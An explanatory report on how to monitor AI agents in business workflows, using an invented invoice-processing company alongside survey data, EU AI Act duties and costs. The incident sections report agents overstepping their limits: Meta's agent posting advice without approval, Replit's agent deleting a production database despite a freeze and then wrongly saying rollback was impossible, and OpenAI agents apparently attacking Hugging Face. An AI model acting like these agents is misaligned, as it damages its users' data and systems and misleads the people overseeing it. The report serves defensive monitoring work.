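Many organisations have apparently not decided who is responsible for AI monitoring. In a Splunk survey published in October 2026, 38% of respondents said their organisation had no clearly defined ownership of it, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026) and Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (2026). Splunk, which belongs to Cisco, sells monitoring software. Cisco's announcement, *Splunk State of Observability 2026* (2026), omits the 38% figure but reports that researchers from Oxford Economics questioned 2,050 IT and engineering professionals in ten countries in February and March 2026.

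The survey didn't include the people who run accounts departments or customer service, so a company whose finance manager checks every payment run could still be among the 38%. Another 42% figure in the survey is also ambiguous. It counts respondents who said their main difficulty in observing AI was that a different team was responsible for it. For some of them, the other team may be the right one, and the only difficulty may be that the two teams don't talk.

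*Announcing the 2026 Observability Forecast* (Young, 2026) reports that New Relic, a second vendor of monitoring software, and the firm Enterprise Technology Research surveyed 2,575 IT and engineering staff. Under30CEO, which summarises New Relic's companion report on finance, says that 44% of respondents overall monitor their agents, compared with 38% of the 278 respondents from financial services, and that 22% of financial firms run agents with no monitoring.

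If 38% of financial firms monitor agents and 22% run them unmonitored, the other 40% presumably have no agents or gave some other answer. If so, about 63% of the financial firms with agents monitor them, well above the 38% for all financial firms. The gap between finance and the whole group is barely larger than chance could produce in a sample of 278.

Both vendors benefit if readers conclude that they need more monitoring. Neither survey establishes whether existing monitoring would detect a wrong payment, although Cisco reports that 56% of Splunk's respondents can't measure things like the quality of a model's answers. New Relic's respondents took 41 minutes on average to find a problem and 54 minutes to fix it, but Wu's silent failures took at least ten times as long to detect as to repair. The results probably differ because survey respondents think of outages, which somebody notices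 within the hour.

### Sending an alarm to someone who can act

Each alarm needs a first recipient, a deadline and a person who takes over if the first one doesn't respond. For the invented company, the list might begin like this:

| Alarm | First recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| No invoices in the mailbox for ten minutes | IT engineer on duty | 30 minutes |
| Several payments queued without an order lookup | Accounts manager | Before the daily batch |
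| Fall in the score on reference tasks | Person who maintains the agent | Same day |
| One doubtful invoice | Clerk's queue | Before that invoice is due |

The accounts manager must have the authority to stop the batch without asking anyone. If neither the manager nor a deputy responds in time, the payment software could hold the affected payments by default. Paying a supplier a day late costs the company less than having to recover a batch of wrong payments. For wages, the better default may be to pay on time and correct any errors later.

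The message has to give the recipient enough information to act. A manager who reads "Since 9:10 the agent has queued 14 payments without an order, total €31,000, batch leaves at 18:00" can decide at once, whereas "Payment error" would require investigation first, much as "502: Bad Gateway" did in Wu's system. The recipient also has to understand the work. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that someone reviewing a flagged case at a bank must judge whether the agent's decision was defensible, which takes both knowledge of the subject and practice in sorting alerts.

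One failure can set off alarms in two departments. Help Net Security describes an agent stuck in a loop that calls an internal service thousands of times a minute. Engineers see a slow system, while the security team sees what looks like an attack. If each team opens its own investigation, one may block the agent while the other is restarting it. A shared list of open incidents, with one person in charge of each incident, prevents this and takes little effort to maintain.

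Few IT departments seem to work that way. Computer Weekly's *Three-quarters of UK IT teams beset by outages due to missing alerts* (2026) reports on an earlier Splunk survey of 1,855 IT and engineering staff, carried out in 2025, which covered IT systems in general rather than agents. Only 21% said they regularly isolate incidents to a specific team, and 13% admitted to deliberately ignoring or suppressing alerts. Even an alarm that reaches the right person is useless if that person has learned to ignore it, so the owner should delete or loosen any alarm that never leads to action.

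### Why outsiders need a way to report failures

People outside an organisation can learn of a failure days before the organisation does, even when it has plenty of engineers. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed an attack that had taken place between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its August technical report. OpenAI also learned only in August that one of its agents had gained access to an Australian government portal in June. Both cases involved a developer's own agents rather than ordinary business deployments, so they don't show how often a company's invoice or service agent would surprise it in this way.

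In the invoice example, the affected party is usually a supplier, and its complaint can easily get lost. A supplier that gets €1,000 instead of €1,200 will probably reply to the address it sent the invoice to. The agent that made the error reads that mailbox, and it may file the complaint as "not an invoice" or reject the attached copy as a duplicate.

It is better to print a separate contact address on every payment notice and have it read by a person who knows which payments the agent handled and who owns the agent. Rao and colleagues cite research that people don't report problems if reporting is too much work or they don't know they can, so a supplier should be able to reply in one sentence without filling in a form. Workshop participants didn't know where to report a model's odd behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw, so the company should find out its developer's and vendors'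 reporting channels in advance. When it reports a fault, it should include the time, the component versions and an example that reproduces the fault.

### How monitors fail without anyone noticing

Monitoring software can fail as silently as the agent it monitors. Wu describes three cases that could also have happened in a much larger organisation.

For months, 67 rule checks in the personal-assistant system passed without testing anything. Wu keeps the system's rules in a file, together with the code that tests each rule. The program that runs the tests looked for this code in one field, but these 67 checks had theirs in a field with a different name. The program therefore ran an empty text, got no error and recorded a pass. A related bug hid checks that crashed. The summary counted only checks with the result "fail" and left out those with the result "error", so the daily audit reported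 that all rules held.

A watchdog is a program that makes sure other programs are running. Wu's was down for seven days after a text-processing tool on the Mac failed on a malformed character, which stopped the whole watchdog. No other program was checking the watchdog, and the lack of alarms looked the same as a week without problems.

Three alarms failed during a nine-hour outage of the gateway that passes messages between an assistant and its user. A filter meant to keep the phone quiet at night suppressed the first alarm's alerts on both channels, including the one reserved for emergencies. A second program detected the problem but only wrote a warning to a log. The third, the restart script, reported success without checking. The alarms were independent on paper, but nobody had ever tested them all on a broken gateway at night.

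### Testing the alarms

The most direct remedy is to plant a fault and see whether the alarm goes off. Wu does this for every new check by breaking the rule it protects, watching for the alarm and then undoing the damage. Wu discovered the 67 empty checks this way, after breaking a rule and seeing the new check still pass. The same practice exposed checks that could never fail because they searched the system's files for a required phrase and found it in their own text.

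In the invoice illustration, a weekly test could work as follows:

1. An engineer sends in an invoice for €1,200 from a made-up supplier, whose bank account the payment software always refuses.
2. After the agent has read it, the engineer changes the recorded amount to €1,000.
3. The engineer notes whether an alarm goes off, who receives it and how long that person takes to respond.
4. The engineer removes the test invoice from the ledger and the payment queue.

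The third step matters because the alarm has to reach a person. A test that ends when the monitor logs "alarm sent" would have missed the filter that kept Wu's phone quiet. Some tests should therefore run at night or during the accounts manager's holiday, with no warning to the person on duty.

Planted faults also give a rough estimate of recall. If the monitor catches 18 of 20, its estimated recall is 90%, but with so few tests the true value could be anywhere from 68% to 99%. The estimate applies only to the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant. More frequent tests also reveal a broken monitor sooner. With a weekly test, a monitor that fails at a random moment goes unnoticed for three and a half days on average.

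**Alarms should not depend on the system being monitored.** After the outage, Wu required alerts about the gateway to travel by a route that would still work if the gateway failed. The invoice company would break this rule if it sent its alarms by email, because a mail server failure would stop both the invoices and the alarm. A text message from a separate provider would still get through. The monitor should also have its own login and run on a different machine from the agent.

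Wu's watchdog now has a heartbeat check of its own. It updates a small file at each run, and an independent job raises an alarm if the file gets too old. The monitor's report should also include the number of checks that ran, because "no failures" can mean that nothing ran. This count would have exposed the checks that crashed but not the 67 empty ones, which ran and passed, so the company also needs to plant faults to test whether the checks catch them.

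A second monitor can fail too. If each of two monitors is down on 1% of days for unrelated reasons, both are down on one day in 10,000. If they share a server that fails on one day in 1,000, both are down about ten times as often. A third monitor on the same server would hardly help. The chain has to end with a person who expects a message. For example, the accounts manager could receive a one-line report at nine every morning, with instructions to call IT if it doesn't arrive. A deputy could do the same during the manager's holidays.

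### Turning incidents into lasting checks

In Wu's audit of the first 15 incidents, the existing rule checks could not have fully prevented any, though they could have given a partial early warning of two. The checks added afterwards blocked at least half of the recurrences in 13 of the 15 cases, but that figure depends on the judgement of Wu and Claude, who wrote those checks.

How well an organisation prevents a failure from recurring depends on what people do after the repair. Wu repaired a program that was missing a line to load code it needed, but two days later an automatic tool introduced the same mistake into eight other programs. Writing down a general rule helps only while people remember it. Wu therefore turned some rules into programs that search all the code every day, and none of the failures they covered had recurred by the end of the study. This is encouraging, but some of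 the searches were only weeks old by then.

Wu also attacked the system in 16 ways, ten copied from known incidents and six aimed at suspected blind spots. The checks missed some attacks on the first run, which led to new checks, and eventually caught all 16. The six attacks on suspected blind spots would be more instructive for the invoice company. Once a quarter, the accounts manager and the engineer could spend an hour asking what could break without either of them noticing, and then break it in a test copy of the system.

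### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act makes monitoring a legal duty for both providers (roughly, developers) and deployers of "high-risk" systems. These systems generally include agents that rank job applicants or assess whether a person is creditworthy, but invoice processing is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

Article 26 requires deployers to use the system according to its instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor how the system operates. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend its use. After a serious incident, they must inform the provider immediately, then the authorities.

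After a sale, Article 72 requires providers to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. Some of that data may come from deployers, which again raises the problem that neither providers nor deployers see the whole workflow.

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights. The provider usually has 15 days to report after it or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread breach or a disruption of critical infrastructure.

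The 15-day reporting limit starts only when somebody becomes aware of a failure, so it does not help detect the failure sooner. An applicant-ranking agent could wrongly reject people for four months before anyone noticed and the limit began. Earlier detection depends on the monitoring duties in Articles 26 and 72, but neither article prescribes particular monitoring points or a maximum detection delay.

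An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, as the National Law Review reported that month. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as machinery and medical devices.

### How long to keep the logs

Article 26 also requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, in particular data-protection law, provides otherwise. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by contrast, allows an organisation to hold only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and only for as long as it needs them. It has no exception for logs, and it applies to the invoice agent even though the high-risk duties don't. Both a sole trader's bank details and a record of which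 clerk answered which alarm are personal data.

Deleting logs too soon can destroy the evidence of a slow failure. SaaStr's agent had received incomplete data for about four months before staff noticed. If a company in that situation deleted its logs after 30 days, it could no longer find out when the problem began or which customers it had affected.

The company can reduce the conflict by separating the logs by content. It could keep times, tool names, component versions and error codes for a year, and the full text of invoices and model calls for 90 days, with an extension for any case under investigation. In the logs kept for a year, it could replace each bank account number with a code. This lowers the risk but doesn't take the data outside the GDPR, because the company can still link the code to the supplier. Rao and colleagues cite a similar warning that times and details in agents'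 activity records can identify a user even without a name. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend deciding at the log-format design stage what to log, who may read it and how long to keep it, since these choices are hard to add later.

Logs may contain personal data that the company can't legally share with a vendor or developer without consent, and contracts with business customers may also forbid sharing it, according to other research in Rao and colleagues' review. The engineer can often avoid the problem by sending a fictitious invoice that triggers the same fault.

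## Where should the first monitors go when money and attention are limited?

Each monitor in the invoice illustration needs somebody to build it, test it and answer its alarms, so the company can't start with all of them. Advice differs on where to begin. Partnership on AI would start with the agent's actions, Google's reliability engineers with harm that users feel, and data teams with the inputs.

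### Actions, symptoms or inputs

In its September 2025 report, Partnership on AI recommends real-time failure detection. This is automated monitoring that follows an agent while it works, flags anomalies, and either stops the agent or calls in a person. How much of it an agent needs depends on three factors:

- **Stakes:** how much harm could a failure do?
- **Reversibility:** how easily can somebody undo the action? Payments, deleted data and sent messages count as irreversible.
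- **Affordances:** what does the agent's design allow it to do? An agent that chooses its own tools and remembers earlier sessions can fail in more ways than one with a fixed set of tools.

Because no single control catches everything, Partnership on AI recommends checks before an action, during it and across several steps. The invoice agent handles bank details and starts payments, so its errors are high-stakes and hard to reverse. Its fixed workflow does limit what else it can do. By this reasoning, the most careful checks belong just before the money leaves.

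Google advises engineers to put much more effort into catching symptoms (what is broken for the user) than causes (why it is broken). One alarm for slow pages covers the dozens of reasons a website can be slow, while an alarm for each cause misses the causes nobody thought of and goes off for some that do no harm. Google makes exceptions for causes that are very definite and very imminent, and for simple rules that detect a sudden change in the number of requests. The alarm for an empty mailbox is close to such a rule. O'Reilly's *Reduce toil through better alerting* applies a similar idea to the order in which a team builds alerts, starting with reactive ones, adding proactive ones once those are solid, and leaving investigative ones until last.

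Google's advice is hard to apply directly to invoices because the clearest symptom, a supplier not receiving the right amount, may take weeks to appear. The company can look for an earlier symptom by comparing the payment queue with the original invoices before the batch goes out. A queued amount that differs from its invoice is wrong whatever the cause, and at that point nobody has lost anything.

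Data teams start at the other end of the workflow, where data enters, because a wrong value is easiest to correct before any program has used it. After that, somebody has to find it in the ledger, the payments and the reports. Thoughtworks' rule for diagnosis codes, which blocks outdated data and notifies the team responsible for it, is a typical example. Experiments by Kaynar and colleagues also offer some support for this approach, since agents gave false answers most often when a tool returned incomplete data.

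### Where the advice conflicts

Much of the disagreement is only apparent, because each group is deciding something different. Partnership on AI considers which actions need a check, Google considers what justifies interrupting a person, and data teams consider which data a program may use. The invoice company can follow all three by automatically holding back an incomplete price list and telling the person who can replace it.

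Partnership on AI and Google disagree about unusual patterns that may be harmless. Partnership on AI wants anomalies flagged, and data teams often raise an alarm when the mix of values in their data shifts. Google says that, outside narrow security audits, engineers should never trigger an alert just because "something seems a bit weird". Google's rule suits the invoice agent better for alarms that interrupt someone, because most alarms about rare failures are false. The company can still use anomalies to decide which invoices the clerk checks first.

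For irreversible actions, the company should keep rules that rarely trigger and test them with planted faults to make sure they still work. A rule that holds any payment batch worth three times the usual total might act only once in five years and still prevent the company's most expensive mistake. Google, by contrast, suggests that teams consider removing alarms they rarely use, which for some of its teams means less than once a quarter.

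### The same fault, found by different checks

Suppose a fault starts when work begins at 8 a.m. and spoils 5% of the invoices in the illustration, or 30 a day. The payment batch leaves at 6 p.m. The table assumes that each check can detect the fault and that someone holds the batch as soon as it does.

| Check | Bad invoices handled by then | Bad payments that leave |
|---|---|---|
| Input alarm within an hour | About 3 | None |
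| Reference tasks, daily at 8:00 | Up to 30 | Up to 30 |
| Reference tasks, daily at 17:00 | About 27 | None |
| Clerk's 12 random checks, late in the day | About 78 on average | About 48 on average |
| Supplier statements, every 20 working days | Up to 600 | Up to 600 |

Running the reference tasks at five in the afternoon instead of eight in the morning costs nothing extra and prevents up to 30 wrong payments. A fault that began after five could still cause about three wrong payments that evening.

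The clerk also does better late in the day. They take 2.6 working days on average to find the first bad invoice, but if they find it before six, the company can still stop that day's 30 bad payments.

Holding the batch only gains time, because somebody still has to find the bad payments among the day's 600. If they all involve one supplier or one currency, a database query will find them in minutes. If they are scattered at random, the clerk will need 30 hours to check every invoice, and the company will have to decide whether to pay most suppliers late.

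### Which checks would find the fault at all

The ranking changes once the cause of the fault is known. The next table takes four possible causes, each affecting 30 invoices a day, and shows how many bad or missing invoices would accumulate before each check found the fault. The input checks in this comparison count invoices by supplier and test the data files, but don't examine invoice layouts.

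| Cause | Input checks | Reference tasks | Clerk's sample | Supplier statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dollar rate in the exchange-rate table | 3 | Not found | 78 | Up to 600 |
| Model update that misreads digits | Not found | Up to 30 | 78 | Up to 600 |
| Redesigned invoices, read before tax | Not found | Not found | 78 | Up to 600 |
| Mail rule that diverts one supplier | 10 | Not found | Not found | Up to 600 |

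The reference tasks use old invoices with stored exchange rates, so they don't reveal a new rate or layout. The clerk samples only invoices that the agent has handled, so he or she never sees the diverted ones. An alarm that goes off when a supplier's invoices stop arriving would detect those. If the supplier normally sends three invoices an hour, the company could set the alarm to go off after three hours and 20 minutes, when ten are missing.

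Checking supplier statements is the slowest check but the only one that finds all four faults. Checks near the end of the workflow generally catch more kinds of fault, because many faults lead to the same wrong or missing payment. Supplier statements still miss false invoices from fraudsters, who won't send a statement afterwards.

The figure for reference tasks is also optimistic. If the model update affects 5% of invoices at random, there is about an 8% chance (0.95^50) that none of 50 reference tasks is affected.

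To choose a first check, the company needs to estimate how often each fault occurs. Suppose each occurs once a year and the company already compares supplier statements. That leaves up to 2,400 bad or missing invoices a year. Adding just one more check would reduce this to 1,830 with reference tasks, about 1,210 with input checks, or about 830 with the clerk's sample. The sample does best because it finds three of the four faults, even though another check is faster for two of them. With both the sample and the input checks, about 170 would remain, and adding reference tasks would cut that to about 120.

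This order depends on the assumed fault frequencies. If faults in the incoming data and mail were about 1.6 times as common as each of the other two kinds, input checks would come first. Model faults would have to be more than 20 times as common as each of the others before reference tasks came first. A company that has recorded its past incidents can use its own frequencies instead of these invented ones.

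### Two incidents in which detection came too late

In March 2026, an AI agent at Meta contributed to exposing data inside the company. The original account, The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*, draws on internal messages and an incident report. An engineer asked the in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval.

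A second employee followed the advice, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*. For nearly two hours afterwards, employees without permission could reach systems containing sensitive company and user data. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. A spokesperson confirmed it but said nobody had mishandled user data.

Two hours is quick compared with the days that Wu's failures lasted. A faster alarm would have shortened the exposure, but it could not have undone the access people had already had. To prevent the exposure, Meta would have needed a check before the agent posted its answer or before the second employee acted on it.

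A monitor focused on the agent's most dangerous tools might have missed this case, because the agent only posted a message. Partnership on AI counts sending messages as irreversible, but many companies would probably treat an internal forum as low-risk. The post was labelled as AI-generated, but the second employee acted on it anyway. Requiring a second person to approve changes to access rights could have helped, whether the bad advice came from an agent or a colleague.

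The other incident, in July 2025, involved a coding agent from the software company Replit. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was using it to build an app around a database of business contacts. SaaStr gives its own account in *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding*. The agent had direct access to the production database, which held live business data, and ran destructive commands on it after some queries returned nothing. It had also kept changing the code despite a freeze and eleven warnings in capital letters. SaaStr admits it hadn't realised that the preview and development versions shared a database.

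Lemkin discovered the deletion when he returned to the project, according to a Fast Company article quoted in Universidad de Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. An alarm after the deletion would have come too late, because the records were gone as soon as the database carried out the commands.

The agent told Lemkin that rolling back the database was impossible, but he wrote in an 18 July post, reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue*, that the rollback had worked. An organisation should therefore practise restoring its data before an incident and not rely on the agent to know whether the data can be restored.

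Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called this unacceptable. According to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database called it a catastrophic failure* (2025), he announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a planning-only mode for the agent. Replit's current documentation (*Development and production*) says that the agent now reads production data through a read-only copy. It can't delete live records through that copy, so preventing this failure no longer depends on anyone noticing an alarm.

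An alarm prevents harm only if:

detection delay + response time < time until the harm is done

If the invoice agent starts failing at 9 a.m., the company has nine hours before the batch goes out. That is ample time for an alarm within an hour and a response within 30 minutes. Replit's agent left no time to respond, so only restricting what it could do or keeping a copy of the data could have helped.

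Srikumar and Nguyen argue that restricting agents can't replace monitoring them, because restrictions work only against failures somebody has predicted. The Replit case supports restrictions, since it is easy to predict that an agent able to delete live data may one day do so. But few people would have predicted that a forum post could expose user data, so the Meta case supports Srikumar and Nguyen's argument.

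### What monitoring costs

Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents. More recent figures suggest that careful design can make it much cheaper. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic reduced the extra computing for its classifiers, which check a model's output for policy violations, from 23% to about 1%. Anthropic did this by running a light check on everything and the expensive check only on the small share that the light one flags. The total is easy to calculate:

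extra cost = cost of light check + share flagged × cost of full check

For example, if the light check adds 0.5% and flags 2% of cases, and the full check would add 23% if run on everything, the total is 0.5% + 0.02 × 23%, or about 1%. But the full check never runs on cases the light check misses, so if the light check flags 80% of wrong invoices and the full check confirms 90% of those, they catch only 72% together. Anthropic's saving may also be harder to achieve for invoices, because a wrong amount may look as ordinary as a right one.

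At 600 invoices a day, people's time probably costs more than computing. The figures below are invented: the agent costs €0.10 per invoice, the clerk's time costs €30 an hour, and checking one invoice takes three minutes.

| Item | Cost per day |
|---|---|
| Running the agent | €60 |
| Model judge that adds 23% | €14 |
| Model judge that costs as much as the agent | €60 |
| Clerk's 12 random checks | €18 |
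| Clerk reading 35 alarms, 30 of them false | €53 |
| Clerk checking every invoice | €900 |

Halving the number of false alarms would save about €22 a day, compared with €7 from halving the price of the cheaper judge. A company with these costs should therefore choose the more precise judge, even if it costs somewhat more.

**Storage** is cheap at this scale. Even if every invoice produced a trace of 100,000 tokens, a length that Huo and colleagues associate with long tasks, the company would collect about 240 megabytes a day, assuming four characters per token. That is 60 gigabytes in a year of 250 working days, and an ordinary hard disk can hold many years of these traces.

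Srikumar and Nguyen argue that a bank with thousands of new clients a day can't feasibly log every model call and reasoning step. They point out that network-security teams sample instead, for instance by logging one data packet in 1,000. At that rate, the invoice company would get only one trace every other working day, which is too few to be useful.

Creating records may cost more than keeping them. Partnership on AI found in a separate report, *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, that the software frameworks used to build agents don't consistently generate the records companies need for monitoring. Somebody then has to add the missing ones.

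Copies that make an action reversible also take up space. Replit's *Data recovery* explains that customers pay for a production database's stored history, which grows as more data changes. A company whose records change constantly will pay more to be able to restore earlier versions.

**Delay** matters little to the invoice company, which can check payments until six in the evening without making any of them late. A customer waiting for a refund in a chat window will tolerate a check that takes seconds, but probably not one that takes hours.

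Attention is probably the scarcest resource. In a Google team of 10 to 12 reliability engineers, one or sometimes two people work mainly on monitoring, which is 8% to 20% of the team. For one engineer, the same share would be roughly half a day to a full day each week. This is only a rough guide, because the staffing figures come from a handbook published in 2016 and Google's systems are far larger than an invoice workflow.

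Google also describes how the engineers responsible for Bigtable, a database service, improved their monitoring by turning some of it off. They had been receiving so many alerts about slow requests that they often missed the problems that affected users. They temporarily relaxed their performance target and disabled email alerts, which gave them time to fix the underlying faults. This is one company's anecdote, without figures, but it suggests that adding an alarm can make monitoring worse if nobody has time to respond to it.

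### An order for three agents

Srikumar and Nguyen observe that companies currently choose what to monitor based on engineering budgets, and recommend that they choose based on risk instead. The table applies this recommendation to the invoice agent and two other invented agents, one that grants customer refunds and one that writes weekly internal reports.

| Priority | Invoices | Customer refunds | Internal reports |
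|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rules on the payment queue before the batch leaves | Rules and a limit on each refund before payment | Arrival, completeness and age of the source data |
| 2 | Invoices received against invoices accounted for, every hour | Share of requests refunded, every day | Heartbeat check on delivery |
| 3 | Clerk's random sample, late in the day | Random sample of refunds and refusals | A few totals against the system of record |
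| 4 | Checks on exchange rates and price lists | Reference tasks after each update | Occasional reading by a subject expert |
| 5 | Reference tasks an hour before the batch | Patterns in traces | – |

For invoices, the rules come first because they cover all 600 invoices and run while the company can still stop a payment. Ordinary code can check, for example, that the amount includes tax, that the bank account is the one on file, and that nobody has already paid the invoice. The hourly comparison comes second because it finds invoices that never reached the agent, which the rules and the clerk would both miss. It must use a mail log recorded before the sorting rules run. The clerk's sample comes third, to find faults that nobody has written a rule for. Input checks and reference tasks come next because they detect faults from particular causes sooner, and monthly supplier statements remain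 as a backstop.

The refund agent pays customers immediately, so the company has no daily batch of payments to check for mistakes. A program should therefore compare each refund with the order system before the agent pays it, and send large refunds to a person for review. The company can't rely mainly on complaints to find mistakes, because customers complain when they are wrongly refused a refund but rarely when they receive money they weren't owed.

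Tracking the daily share of requests refunded can catch some of what the rules miss. Suppose the shop gets 50 requests a day and normally grants 60% of them. If the agent starts to grant 90%, daily refunds rise from about 30 to 45. That would almost never happen by chance, so one day is enough to detect the change. A rise from 60% to 65% would take about 750 requests, or 15 working days, to detect. The random sample is meant to catch such small changes, as well as refusals that should have been refunds.

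For an agent that writes internal reports, input checks should come first. A manager who reads a plausible total based on half the data may have no reason to doubt it, and holding the report for an hour until the data is complete does little harm. Partnership on AI counts summarising content as low-stakes work, and staff can correct and resend a wrong report, so monitoring every step in real time would probably not be worth the money. These priorities should change if people start to act on the report without checking it, as the second employee at Meta did with the agent's advice. If the purchasing department orders stock directly from the weekly figures, the most important check belongs just before the order goes out.
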